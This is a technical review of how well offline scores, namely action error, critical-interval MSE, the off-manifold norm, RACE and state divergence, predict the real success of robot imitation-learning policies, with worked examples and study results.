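Cowling tested the scores on hardware in late 2026. A low-cost arm, the SO-101, had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling set aside 25 of 225 demonstrations and built training sets of 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 from the rest, each containing the smaller ones. The policy families were ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5, a larger model that also builds on a pretrained vision-language model. Cowling compared the offline scores of 82 checkpoints with the results of 930 rollouts, which used ten standard ball positions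 and lasted up to 30 seconds each.

Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because Cowling also trained it on demonstrations trimmed to remove the idle moments before the demonstrator first moved. Lower error is better, so ρ should be negative.

| Policy | ρ between action error and success | ρ expected from the number of demonstrations alone | ρ among policies with the same demonstrations |
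|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The amount of training data can account for all of the encouraging correlations in the first column. For the second column, Cowling simulated success rates that depended only on how many demonstrations a policy was trained on, and got almost the same correlations. In the last column, which compares policies trained on the same data, none of the values differs from chance.

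The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. That much noise could mask a modest correlation. But action error did not reflect at least one real difference between seeds. Four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations left the rest position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, while their action errors differed by about 1%.

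Between policy types, lower action error went with less success. With 200 demonstrations, ρ between error and success rate was +0.90 across the five rows of the table. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. Part of this comes from the different chunk lengths, since ACT had to predict 100 steps and Diffusion Policy only 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the only pair that can be compared fairly, because both execute 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their action errors were 4.98 and 5.11, and their success rates were 38% and 73%.

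Nearly all of that gap came from rollouts in which the arm never moved. This happened in 96% of rollouts for untrimmed Diffusion Policy, 47% for SmolVLA, and none for ACT or π0.5. When the arm did move, SmolVLA and π0.5 succeeded about equally often, at 71% and 73%. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Worse, they often begin with the arm still, and a policy that stays still is correct on those frames.

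In matched comparisons, trimming the idle frames raised Diffusion Policy's successes from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70, while its validation scores got slightly worse. The trimmed recordings contain different frames, so the scores before and after aren't strictly comparable, but neither set indicated the improvement. Lighting also affected the results. The room was dimmer during the tests than during the recordings, and in brighter light the untrimmed policies started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2. A validation set recorded under the training conditions won't reflect that kind of change either. Cowling suggests a direct offline check, not yet tried, of whether the policy's predicted actions on the opening frames would move the arm within a second.

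With the failed starts removed, SmolVLA's action error correlated with success at −0.81. Cowling reads this as a sign that action error predicts success once the arm is moving. That may be true, but the correlation again pools policies trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and Cowling doesn't report a comparison of policies trained on the same data.

All of this evidence comes from one task on one arm in one laboratory, and the paper presents it as a detailed case study. The failure to start may be much rarer elsewhere. The confounding by amount of data is likely to be more general, since more demonstrations usually improve both numbers.

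### Larger samples from simulation

Simulated studies can measure success far more precisely. In November 2026, *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* tested every model in 1,000 simulated trials of moving a chess king between two named squares. This is the study in which the policy with the lowest validation loss, trained on 100 demonstrations, never succeeded. The loss reached its minimum too early, since no model succeeded before about 4,000 updates, however many demonstrations it had.

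Action error did not lead to that mistake, since it kept falling throughout training, but it was nearly the same for good and poor datasets. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five dataset sizes, from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations, while success ranged from 8% to 48%. This is probably partly because the scripted demonstrator varied its speed and aim at random from episode to episode, so even an excellent policy would have missed the recorded action by a fair distance.

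In the chess study, one policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations succeeded 29% of the time before a final stretch of training in which the learning rate fell to zero, and 60% of the time afterward. Success rates measured partway through a run at a constant learning rate can be lower than the final rate, so it may be too early to compare candidates at that point. The action errors above were measured before this final stretch and the success rates after it, which may make the relationship between them less clear. Each setting also had only one training run.

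The strongest evidence in favour of action error comes from Yang and colleagues. Across 50 policies of one design on simulated kitchen tasks, each tested in 3,450 episodes, action error correlated with success at −0.98. But the policies were trained on between 50 and 2,900 demonstrations per task, so the pooled figure has the same problem as Cowling's. Recomputing ρ from the published results separately for each amount of data gives values between about −0.4 and −0.95. These correlations are weaker but not negligible, and they suggest that action error can help to choose a network size when success is measured well. Much of the correlation is due to the smallest network, which had the highest error and the lowest success at every data size. Without that network, ρ at 300 demonstrations per task is about +0.2.

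Yang and colleagues warn against using action error to rank policies that are close together. In both seeds, giving the policy ten past observations instead of five lowered the error, from 0.138 to 0.132, but also lowered success, from 50.7% to 48.3%. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compares 67 offline metrics with success at dexterous manipulation on real robots and also reports that validation loss does not rank checkpoints.

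### What action error is still good for

Action error is best supported as a way to decide how long to train. It was reliable when Huang and colleagues varied only the number of training steps, and in the chess study it correctly favoured longer training. In Cowling's runs it levelled off within the first 20 to 40% of ACT's schedule. For Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations it was still falling when training ended, which is a good reason to train longer. Action error is needed to choose the training length for diffusion and flow-matching policies, because stopping on validation loss would end training almost at once.

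A flat curve is less informative than a falling one. Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so that study can't show whether success levelled off along with the error. Cowling also cites a community experiment in which ACT's simulated success rose by more than 15% while its validation loss changed by 2%. The cautious rule is to train at least until action error flattens, then keep the last checkpoint unless the error has clearly risen. Keeping the last checkpoint often makes little difference to action error. Cowling's final checkpoints were within 5.3% of the best action error in their runs, and typically within 1%.

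Action error also helps identify broken runs. A wrong list of training episodes or a faulty training recipe tends to produce an error that stands out from those of otherwise similar runs. The normal spread between seeds is about 1% for SmolVLA in Cowling's study, and 4 to 7% for ACT, so if a run's error is 30% above that of similar runs, it is worth checking its data and settings before testing it on a robot.

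## Corrected action-error scores

Three recent scores are meant to improve on plain action error by weighting errors by their consequences, and all three can be computed from recorded demonstrations alone. Critical-interval MSE leaves out the moments that don't decide the task. The off-manifold norm leaves out errors in directions where the demonstrator's actions vary. RACE compares the size of each error with how much the demonstrator's actions differ between similar states.

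### Counting only the decisive moments

Huang and colleagues compute critical-interval MSE in four steps.

1. **Find the decisive segments.** An AI agent that can read images looks through each validation video and marks the segments that determine success. Its instructions are the same for every task. A segment counts if the robot is about to make purposeful contact, is placing or aligning something near a target, or is doing something visibly difficult or risky. If the demonstrator tried the same step several times, only the last attempt counts. All other frames get no weight.

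2. **Smooth the predictions as the robot would.** Successive chunks overlap, so a policy predicts the same moment several times. Many robots execute the average of the last H predictions, a method known as temporal ensembling, and the score applies the same averaging before it measures any error.

3. **Allow small differences in timing.** Suppose the demonstrator's gripper is at heights of 4, 4, 3 and 2 cm over four steps, and the policy predicts 4, 3, 2 and 2. The policy makes the same movement one step early, yet its mean squared error is 0.5 cm². Dynamic time warping matches each predicted action to a recorded one up to w steps away, keeping both sequences in order, and picks the matching with the lowest average error. With w = 1, the error here is 0.

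4. **Take the median.** Despite the name, the final score is the median of the squared errors over all the marked frames. The raw MSE in the comparisons below is also a median, taken over whole demonstrations.

The test ran 27 policies on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 trials per policy on each task. The rank correlation with success was −0.87 for critical-interval MSE and −0.61 for raw MSE. Raw MSE was lowest for a policy that succeeded 10.8% of the time, while critical-interval MSE was lowest for the best policy, which succeeded 53.3% of the time. That policy was far ahead of the others, which may have made it easy to identify. Without it, the policy with the lowest critical-interval MSE would still have had a success rate within about one percentage point of the best remaining policy's.

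The table gives the results within each family of similar policies:

| What varied | Policies | ρ, raw MSE | ρ, critical-interval MSE | Regret, raw MSE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 25.8 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 | 9.2 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 | 1.3 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 2.9 |
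| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 | 0.8 |

Critical-interval MSE had zero regret in every family. Its average correlation within families was −0.89, about the same as the pooled value, while the average for raw MSE was −0.41. The families are tiny, but these within-family results are much better evidence than a pooled correlation alone.

The +0.90 for raw MSE is based partly on differences in success rate that are within the noise. The policies trained on 40% to 100% of the data succeeded between 17.5% and 20.0% of the time, with 240 trials each. Only the policy trained on 20% of the data was clearly worse, at 10.8%. Raw MSE ranked that policy first, while critical-interval MSE ranked it last.

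Most of the improvement comes from the choice of segments. Adding only the segments to raw MSE moved the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78, while adding only smoothing or time warping moved it to about −0.67. The segments don't have to be exact, since shifting them by up to 40% of their length made little difference. Rescaling errors by the size of the movement helped much less, so the improvement isn't just due to the robot moving slowly at decisive moments.

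Huang and colleagues also tested policies under conditions that differed from training, using validation demonstrations that matched the new conditions. When objects appeared in new positions, the correlation was −0.88 for critical-interval MSE and −0.77 for raw MSE. With new backgrounds and table textures, the correlations were about equal, at −0.66 and −0.68, but selecting by critical-interval MSE gave a much better policy (regret of 1.4 points instead of 12.5). On unseen tasks, critical-interval MSE improved the correlation from −0.36 to −0.69, but selecting by either score gave a policy 12 points below the best. Many policies almost never succeeded in the last two settings, so their success rates differed little.

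The results on a real arm are weaker. Each of the eight comparisons (four tasks, each with new objects and with new environments) covered four policies trained on different amounts of data. Choosing by critical-interval MSE gave the best policy in four comparisons, and choosing by raw MSE gave it in two, the number expected from random choice. Always choosing the policy with the most training data would also have been right in four. For unplugging a charger in new environments, both scores ranked the worst policy first. Different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations for that task and for towel folding, and a policy can look inaccurate merely because it moves in another operator's style.

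### Ignoring errors along the demonstrator's own directions

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) introduced the off-manifold norm to explain why some policies succeed more often than others with the same action error. On Tool-Hang, a simulated high-precision task, one flow-matching policy succeeded 6% of the time when it generated each action in one step and 68% of the time when it used nine steps. Its action error hardly changed, from 0.093 to 0.089.

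To compute the norm for a predicted action a, one finds the k recorded states closest to the current one and collects the demonstrator's actions there as the columns of a matrix A. Then

off-manifold norm = the smallest possible value of ‖a − A·c‖

where c is any list of k weights. The norm is therefore the part of the action that no weighted combination of the neighbouring actions can reproduce. Suppose the two nearest recorded actions move the gripper 1 cm forward and 1 cm to the left. Any horizontal movement is a combination of the two, so a prediction of 3 cm backward, 2 cm right and 0.1 cm up has a norm of only 0.1. This makes sense if height is what matters, as it might be when sliding a part along a surface. But the norm ignores the size and sign of the error within the plane, so a policy that did the exact opposite of the demonstrator would get a perfect score.

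If the number of neighbours, k, is at least as large as the number of values in an action, the neighbours can usually reproduce any action, so every policy scores 0. The norm works only because a chunk contains many values.

Pan and colleagues measured the norm in states off the demonstrator's path, which they reached by adding noise to a recorded action and running it in the simulator. This tests how the policy responds after a small mistake, and it requires access to the environment but not to its reward. When they compared five training methods on 32 states of one task, the methods that succeeded more often had lower norms. That supports their explanation, but it is little evidence that the norm can be used to choose between checkpoints. Kim and colleagues later used it for that purpose, but they computed it on recorded trajectories. Their version needs no simulator, but it doesn't test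 how the policy recovers from a mistake.

### Comparing errors with the demonstrator's variation

Kim and colleagues propose RACE, a score based on the idea that an error is probably tolerable if the demonstrator's own actions vary by as much in similar states. Actions vary a lot in free space and very little when a lid has to line up with a box.

For each recorded observation, RACE finds the k most similar observations in the validation set, using image features and the robot's own position readings. It measures the distances between the demonstrator's action chunks at those observations and sets the threshold η to a chosen quantile q of those distances. Translation and rotation have different units, so each has its own threshold. The thresholds depend only on the demonstrations, so they are the same for every checkpoint.

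If the policy's error in group g is δ_g, the score for that group is

w_g = exp(−max(0, δ_g/η_g − 1))

An error up to the threshold costs nothing, and the score falls exponentially beyond it. RACE then combines the G groups into one score for the step:

p = −ln((1/G)·Σ exp(−w_g))

This lies between the average and the lowest of the group scores. With a single group, p = w. Finally, RACE keeps a running product of the step scores and averages it over the T steps of the demonstration:

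C_t = p₁·p₂·…·p_t

RACE = (1/T)·(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T)

Once a large error has lowered the product, it stays low, because a robot that has left the demonstrated path may never reach the later recorded states. The last step is to average over all the demonstrations. (For policies that generate actions at random, RACE also averages p over several samples at each step.)

Suppose a demonstration has ten steps, one action group and a threshold of 1 throughout. Policy A has an error of 0.1 at every step except the third, where its error is 2. Policy B has an error of 0.9 at every step.

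- **Mean squared error:** A scores (9 × 0.01 + 4)/10 = 0.41 and B scores 0.81, so A looks better.
- **RACE:** A's score for the third step is exp(−(2 − 1)) = 0.37. Its running product is 1 for two steps and 0.37 for the other eight, which averages 0.49. B never exceeds the threshold, so it scores 1.0 and looks better.

RACE ranks the two policies correctly if A's large error knocks over the cup and B's small ones are harmless. But the score depends heavily on when an error occurs. A would score 0.94 if it made the same mistake at the tenth step, even though many tasks succeed or fail at the end, when the robot inserts or releases something. RACE also leaves out open-or-close gripper commands, so it doesn't directly penalize a policy that never closes its gripper.

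Variation isn't always a sign of tolerance either. If a demonstrator passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the threshold is so high that a policy can drive straight into the obstacle and still get a perfect score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the variation can't show whether a policy would recover from an error.

### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

In the most direct test of the idea, Kim and colleagues disturbed one trained policy for a simulated box-closing task in two ways. Mild noise at every step reduced the success rate by 4 percentage points, while stronger noise only during lid alignment reduced it by 40. They had matched the disturbances so that each changed action error by about 2.5%. The off-manifold norm also changed by about 2% in both cases, but RACE fell by 1.4% with the mild noise and 53% with the stronger noise.

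In the main simulation, Kim and colleagues compared checkpoints within each training run of a flow-matching policy on eight two-armed tasks. They computed each score on ten successful trajectories from three sources: held-out demonstrations, rollouts of a separately trained policy, and rollouts with added noise. The table gives the regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst checkpoints, averaged over the tasks.

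| Score | Held-out demonstrations | Successful rollouts | Successful rollouts with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Validation loss | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Action error | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

RACE's average rank correlations with success were 0.83, 0.80 and 0.78. Those of validation loss, with the sign flipped so that higher is better, were 0.52, −0.11 and −0.47. (In the second column, the results for two of the tasks are nearly identical, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out changes no average by more than 0.03.)

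Only the first column applies to someone who has just demonstrations, and RACE's advantage in that column comes from two tasks. Validation loss ranked the checkpoints largely backwards on sorting cans (−0.89) and making coffee (−0.40), where RACE scored 0.82 and 0.59. On the other six tasks, validation loss averaged 0.91 and RACE 0.87. RACE seems to help more by preventing an occasional very bad choice than by improving ordinary ones. That protection is still valuable because the demonstrations don't show which tasks will go wrong.

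These runs also weaken the case for using action error to decide how long to train. On five of the eight tasks, checkpoints with lower action error on held-out demonstrations tended to succeed less often. The comparison omits the simplest rule, keeping the last checkpoint, so it is unclear how much any of the scores would have improved on it.

Kim and colleagues ran 1,800 rollouts on a real robot arm: 30 for each of ten checkpoints on six tasks, three with Diffusion Policy and three with π0.5. For Diffusion Policy, validation loss and action error ranked the checkpoints roughly in reverse, while RACE's ranking agreed with the ranking by success rate on all three tasks. For π0.5, the simpler scores did moderately well and RACE did better. RACE still made some large mistakes where its correlation with success was good. On the task of putting an apple in a bowl, it had a ρ of 0.83 but an MMRV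 of 0.23, which means that each checkpoint's worst ordering mistake averaged 23 percentage points of success.

Adding successful rollouts of the final policy to the validation set raised ρ to 0.92 and lowered the MMRV to 0.07. But someone has to run the robot and label those successes, and the new trajectories may favour checkpoints that resemble the final one. Another practical problem is that each task had more demonstrations for validation (30) than for training (20). Most people with 50 demonstrations would train on more of them, which might well help more than choosing a better checkpoint.

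### A search through 67 metrics

*From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* covers 281 policies and about 1,700 real trials in which a five-fingered hand had to grasp a network cable connector and plug it into a socket. For each tested checkpoint, the researchers computed all 67 metrics their software offered, including validation loss, many kinds of action error, the smoothness of the predicted movement, and statistics from inside the neural network. None of the three corrected scores was among them.

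With that many metrics, about three would pass an ordinary 5% significance test by luck. The researchers therefore corrected for the number of tests and required each correlation to keep its sign when they removed any single policy. Five metrics passed, all within one group of 21 checkpoints from a single type of diffusion policy performing the insertion step. These metrics were the average speed, length, directness, jerkiness and spectral power of the predicted path, and their correlations with success were between −0.70 and −0.80. The five metrics correlated with one another at 0.82 or more, so they amount to one finding, that checkpoints that predicted short, smooth movements inserted the plug more often.

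No measure of error against the demonstrator passed, and validation loss had a correlation of +0.08 in the same group. No metric predicted success at grasping, and none worked across types of policy. Smoothness would also give a good score to a policy that never moves, because staying still is the shortest and smoothest path. This was the most common failure in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, where the arm often never left its rest position. The corrected scores can also miss this failure when they use only recorded states, because the policy may respond correctly in all the later states that it would never reach by itself.

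### Tuning the score itself

The settings of a corrected score can decide which policy it picks. In the worked example, changing only the threshold changes RACE's choice:

| Threshold | RACE for A | RACE for B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | A |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 | B |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

The threshold depends on the quantile q and the number of neighbours k, and neither has an obviously correct value. In an experiment on four simulated tasks, Kim and colleagues set q to its loosest value, so that the threshold became the largest difference among the neighbours. RACE's average correlation with success fell from 0.76 to 0.31. Replacing the running product with a plain average lowered it only to 0.63, so RACE depends more on the threshold, which needs tuning, than on the running product.

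RACE's correlation averaged 0.80 over all eight tasks and the three sources of trajectories when its settings were chosen separately for each task. With shared settings, the average correlation fell to 0.69 and the regret rose from 0.09 to 0.135, which was still lower than the off-manifold norm's average of 0.19. When only k varied by task, the correlation was 0.75.

Kim and colleagues don't say what the task-specific settings were, how they chose them, or whether they used true success to do so. If they picked the values that ranked the checkpoints best, the 0.80 includes reward leakage. This uncertainty affects most of the evidence for RACE, because the averages of the simulation results above exactly match the figures reported for task-specific settings, and the real-robot experiments also used task-specific settings. Even the 0.69 could be too high if the shared values came from the same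 eight tasks.

Critical-interval MSE has a milder version of the problem. Huang and colleagues used H = 8 and w = 1, which were also the best values in a sweep that compared the score with the true success of the same policies. The possible benefit is small, since the correlation is −0.85 without time warping and −0.80 without smoothing, compared with −0.87 with both. The natural choice for H, the value the robot will use when it runs, also requires no success labels.

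Anyone using these scores on a new task should fix the settings before looking at any results there, ideally with values that worked on other tasks. Recomputing the score with several reasonable settings also helps. If the same checkpoint ranks first each time, the choice at least doesn't depend on an arbitrary number. If the top checkpoint changes, the score hasn't separated the leading candidates, and they should all go on to a real trial.

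## Distances between the states visited by agent and demonstrator

Scores computed from recorded observations miss failures that happen before the policy reaches anything like those observations. Cowling's arm, for example, often never left its rest position. Detecting such failures requires running the policy. State divergence can detect them without a reward by comparing the states the policy visits with those in the demonstrations. It does not use the demonstrator's actions, so recordings of states alone are enough.

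### From rollouts to a distance

Each candidate runs for the same number of episodes, from starting conditions as close as possible to the demonstrator's, and the software stores every state. It then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations. Without this scaling, a joint speed in degrees per second would count for far more than a position in metres. The divisors must be the same for all candidates, or their scores won't be comparable. The two sets of states to compare are the n agent states x₁, …, xₙ and the m demonstration states y₁, …, yₘ.

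The usual measure is the Wasserstein distance, which PWIL approximates for states and actions together. Each agent state gets a mass of 1/n and each demonstration state has room for 1/m. A transport plan Γ specifies how much mass Γᵢⱼ moves from xᵢ to yⱼ, and it has to move all the agent's mass and fill every demonstration state exactly. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W = min over Γ of Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖

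Suppose the state is a single number, the agent visits 0, 1 and 2, and the expert visits 0, 2 and 4. In one dimension, pairing the states in sorted order always gives a transport plan with the smallest average move. Here 0 stays put, 1 moves to 2, and 2 moves to 4. Each move carries a third of the mass, so the distance between the two sets of states is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1. If the coordinate were normalised, this would mean that the agent's states have to move by one standard deviation on average.

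Even a perfect imitator won't score 0 in practice, because no two sets of rollouts are identical. The distance between one half of the demonstrations and the other half is a useful reference. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured distances between the paths of a simulated robot's gripper and found that successful rollouts were about as far from the demonstrations as the demonstrations were from each other. Once several candidates are that close to the demonstrations, the remaining differences in their scores are probably noise.

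### The Sinkhorn approximation

With N points on each side, standard methods for finding the exact plan take time proportional to N³ log N, according to Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey. Ten rollouts and eleven demonstrations of 1,000 steps each already make 110 million pairs of states. Most people therefore use Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds a slightly blurred plan. It minimises

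Σᵢ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ + ε · KL(Γ)

where KL(Γ) measures how far the plan is from spreading every state's mass evenly over all the destinations, and ε sets the amount of blur. The computation starts from a table with the entries exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖/ε). It rescales the rows so that each sums to 1/n, then the columns so that each sums to 1/m, and repeats until both conditions hold. Each round takes time proportional to N².

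Too much blur can reverse a ranking. In this example the expert again visits 0, 2 and 4. One agent copies the expert perfectly, and the other stays at 2 for the whole episode. The table gives the transport cost of each blurred plan.

| ε | Perfect copy | Stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
| Very large | 1.78 | 1.33 |

At ε = 5, the agent that does nothing scores better. With that much blur, the cost is close to the average distance between all pairs of points, which favours an agent that stays in the middle of the expert's states.

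Zhu and colleagues advise setting ε on the scale of typical distances between states, and describe a correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, that subtracts half of each cloud's blurred distance to itself. With this correction, at ε = 5, the perfect copy scores 0 and the motionless agent about 0.65. The correction matters for selection because the self-distance of the agent's states differs between candidates, so without it the bias doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

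Hussenot and colleagues used the Sinkhorn approximation with ε = 5 in their comparison of proxy scores, and mention no such correction. With d normalised coordinates, two states drawn at random are typically about √(2d) apart. For Hopper, a one-legged body with 11 coordinates, this distance is 4.7, about the same as ε. In the table's example, where ε = 5 reverses the ranking, the typical distance is only 2.3, less than half of ε. The blur in their comparison was therefore considerable on the smaller bodies, though probably not enough to reverse a ranking in this way, and it mattered less on bodies with more coordinates.

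The sliced Wasserstein distance is an alternative that takes less computation. It projects all the states onto many random lines, solves the matching problem on each line by sorting, and averages the results.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) tests whether each state the agent visits falls within the support of the demonstrations, the region of states that the demonstrator visits. It uses two neural networks with random initial weights. The target network is never trained, so it maps each state to a fixed but arbitrary list of numbers. The predictor network is trained to reproduce the target's output on the demonstration states. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) explains that the predictor's error is then small for inputs similar to the expert's and large for inputs that deviate from them. Because the target's outputs are arbitrary, training on the demonstrations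 does little to help the predictor match them in unfamiliar regions.

In Hussenot and colleagues' version the target has four layers of 128 units and the predictor two, and the predictor trains for 100 passes over the demonstrations. If f(s) is the target's output for state s and f̂(s) the predictor's, the score for that state is

exp(−‖f(s) − f̂(s)‖)

The RND score is 1 when the two outputs agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge. The policy's score is the average over its episodes. RND is fast because it evaluates each state once instead of comparing it with every demonstration state.

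RND measures whether the agent's states resemble the expert's, but not whether the agent visits all the states it should. An agent that stays at 2 while the expert visits 0, 2 and 4 can get an excellent RND score, because the expert also visits 2. The arm that never leaves its rest position can too, since every demonstration begins there. The Wasserstein distance penalises both, because its transport plan has to move some of the agent's probability mass to every demonstration state.

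### The comparison by Hussenot and colleagues

The main evidence on state divergence comes from a study in which Hussenot and colleagues simulated practitioners who each chose among 25 configurations. Five of its nine tasks come from the OpenAI Gym suite: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The demonstrator for these was an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The other four are hand tasks from the Adroit suite: turning a pen to a given orientation, opening a door, hammering a nail and carrying an object to a target. Their demonstrations came from a public dataset. Each Gym task had 11 demonstrations for training and each Adroit task had 20, with another five held out.

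The study trained 13,500 cloning, adversarial and PWIL agents in all, with a wide range of configurations. The cloning configurations varied in network depth and width, learning rate and regularisation. Those for adversarial imitation included discriminator learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0003 and three reward formulas. Each adversarial or PWIL agent trained for a million steps.

State divergence gave the best selections for all three algorithms. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose the algorithm as well as the configuration, the selected policies earned about as much reward as the demonstrator on both suites. This is a strong result because they measured state divergence on only 10 rollouts per policy, against 50 for the other scores, as it was so slow to compute. It also ranked first in their separate ranking test, on both Spearman's correlation and ROC-AUC.

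Action error did worse than state divergence, as one would expect of a score that ignores the consequences of actions. It still selected policies with at least 75% of the expert's return for some combinations of task and algorithm. RND worked well on the Gym tasks, though not as well as state divergence, but did poorly on Adroit. Hussenot and colleagues suspect that RND works poorly when starting conditions vary a lot. This is plausible, because 20 demonstrations leave many ordinary starting positions outside the region covered by the predictor's training data, so RND may score a competent policy as unfamiliar. Imitation return usually did even worse than action error, partly because an adversarial reward keeps changing during training.

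To test early stopping, Hussenot and colleagues let the practitioners choose from partly trained policies too. With 20 measurements per run, this raised the number of candidates from 25 to 500. Using state divergence to decide when to stop almost always improved the result, unless the final policies had already nearly solved the task. The improvement was largest for PWIL on the Adroit tasks. This finding doesn't carry over to the other proxies, because with a poor proxy, having more candidates creates more chances to pick a bad policy.

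Scoring against the training demonstrations worked about as well as scoring against the held-out ones, and for some pairs it worked better. Hussenot and colleagues suspect this is because there were two to four times as many training demonstrations. They suggest training on all the demonstrations and scoring against the same ones. This seems safe for state divergence, since a policy can't match the demonstrator's states in its own rollouts just by memorising actions. It is riskier for action error, which behavioural cloning directly minimises on those demonstrations.

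State divergence, unlike action error, also chose well between algorithms, with results close to those of the best one. Any bias towards PWIL, whose training objective is a similar distance, was too small to do much harm here. However, a smaller distance does not always mean a higher true reward. *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* (2023) compared imitation methods in five simulated environments, and in one of them, Walker2d, a version of PWIL got closer to the expert's states and actions than the paper's own method but earned less true reward.

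On Adroit, all three algorithms did much better when practitioners chose hyperparameters by true return rather than by a proxy. Hussenot and colleagues conclude that tuning on the reward can make an algorithm look far better than it would be for someone who has no reward. The finding that state divergence matched the demonstrator on Adroit applies when the practitioner is free to switch algorithms from task to task, so someone committed to a single algorithm should expect a larger loss. The reward-based results are also somewhat inflated, because the highest of 500 noisy measurements is likely to be partly luck. On the pen task, cloning tuned by true return clearly outperformed the expert it was copying, which Hussenot and colleagues regard as an artefact of selection.

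All nine tasks were simulated. The demonstrators were competent, and the states gave complete information about the body and the objects. Hussenot and colleagues list poor demonstrations, incomplete observations and image observations as open problems.

### When the distance misleads

**Coordinate scaling.** Normalising each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations gives them all equal weight, whether or not they matter to the task. Suppose a state has 30 coordinates for the joints of a hand and 3 for the position of a ball. One policy moves the hand perfectly but leaves the ball behind, so each ball coordinate is off by 2 standard deviations and the distance is √(3 × 4) = 3.5. Another policy delivers the ball with a different grip, which puts each joint off by 0.7 standard deviations, and the distance is √(30 × 0.49) = 3.8. The policy that failed therefore gets the better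 score. Normalising also exaggerates trivial differences in coordinates that hardly vary in the demonstrations, because it divides by their tiny standard deviations. Zhu and colleagues recommend distances based on task coordinates where they are available. In this example, that would mean giving the ball more weight, which should be decided before anyone sees the candidates' scores.

Straight-line distance can also be a poor guide to which states are nearly right. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the expert's state cannot be reached from a nearby state but can be reached from a more distant one. The paper therefore learns a representation of states first and measures distances there. *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching* (2023) applied different distance measures within one transport-based imitation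 method and found that the choice significantly affected performance.

**Images.** Pixel distances are a poor measure of how much two scenes differ, since a small camera shift changes nearly every pixel. The usual solution is to pass each image through a neural network and compare the resulting lists of numbers, called embeddings. Dadashi and colleagues extended PWIL to images this way, using a distance learned from the demonstrations. For selection, all candidates have to be compared using the same frozen network. If each policy uses its own image encoder, the distances are in different units, and a policy whose encoder maps every image to nearly the same point will appear to match the demonstrator almost perfectly.

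**Varied starting conditions.** If the ball starts in new places during the rollouts, part of the distance reflects those places and not the policy. Running every candidate from the same set of starts at least makes this part similar for all of them. The effect was small in Lin and colleagues' simulated task of putting a bowl on a plate. They compared the gripper paths of different policies, allowing for differences in speed. The median distance between two successful rollouts was 12.0 mm from the same start and 15.7 mm from different starts. When only one of two rollouts from the same start succeeded, it was 38.0 mm. Part of the gap between successful and mixed pairs arose because failed rollouts ran until the time limit, but a smaller gap remained over the first 72 actions.

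The two groups' distances also overlapped. The middle 90% ran from 7.6 to 20.7 mm when both rollouts succeeded and from 16.7 to 82.0 mm when one failed. A single rollout's distance therefore isn't enough to tell whether it succeeded, so a policy's score should average over many rollouts.

**Mixed or poor demonstrations.** Take again the demonstrator who passes an obstacle 10 cm to the left or to the right equally often. One can pool all the demonstrations, or compare each rollout with the nearest demonstration only. Counting just the sideways position at the obstacle, the distances are:

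| Policy | Pooled demonstrations | Nearest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Always passes on the left | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Drives into the obstacle | 10 cm | 10 cm |

The pooled distance doesn't distinguish a policy that always goes left from one that crashes. The nearest-demonstration version does, but it doesn't measure whether the policy reproduces the demonstrator's variety. If the demonstrator went left or right depending on which side was free, a policy that always goes left would get a perfect score even though it would be a bad choice.

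These distances also favor policies that copy the demonstrator's faults. If a robot arm stood idle for a fifth of every demonstration, a policy that starts at once will score worse than one that copies the delay. Partial transport, a variant that Zhu and colleagues describe for suboptimal data, moves only a chosen share of the mass and leaves out the worst matches, but that share must also be set without the true reward.

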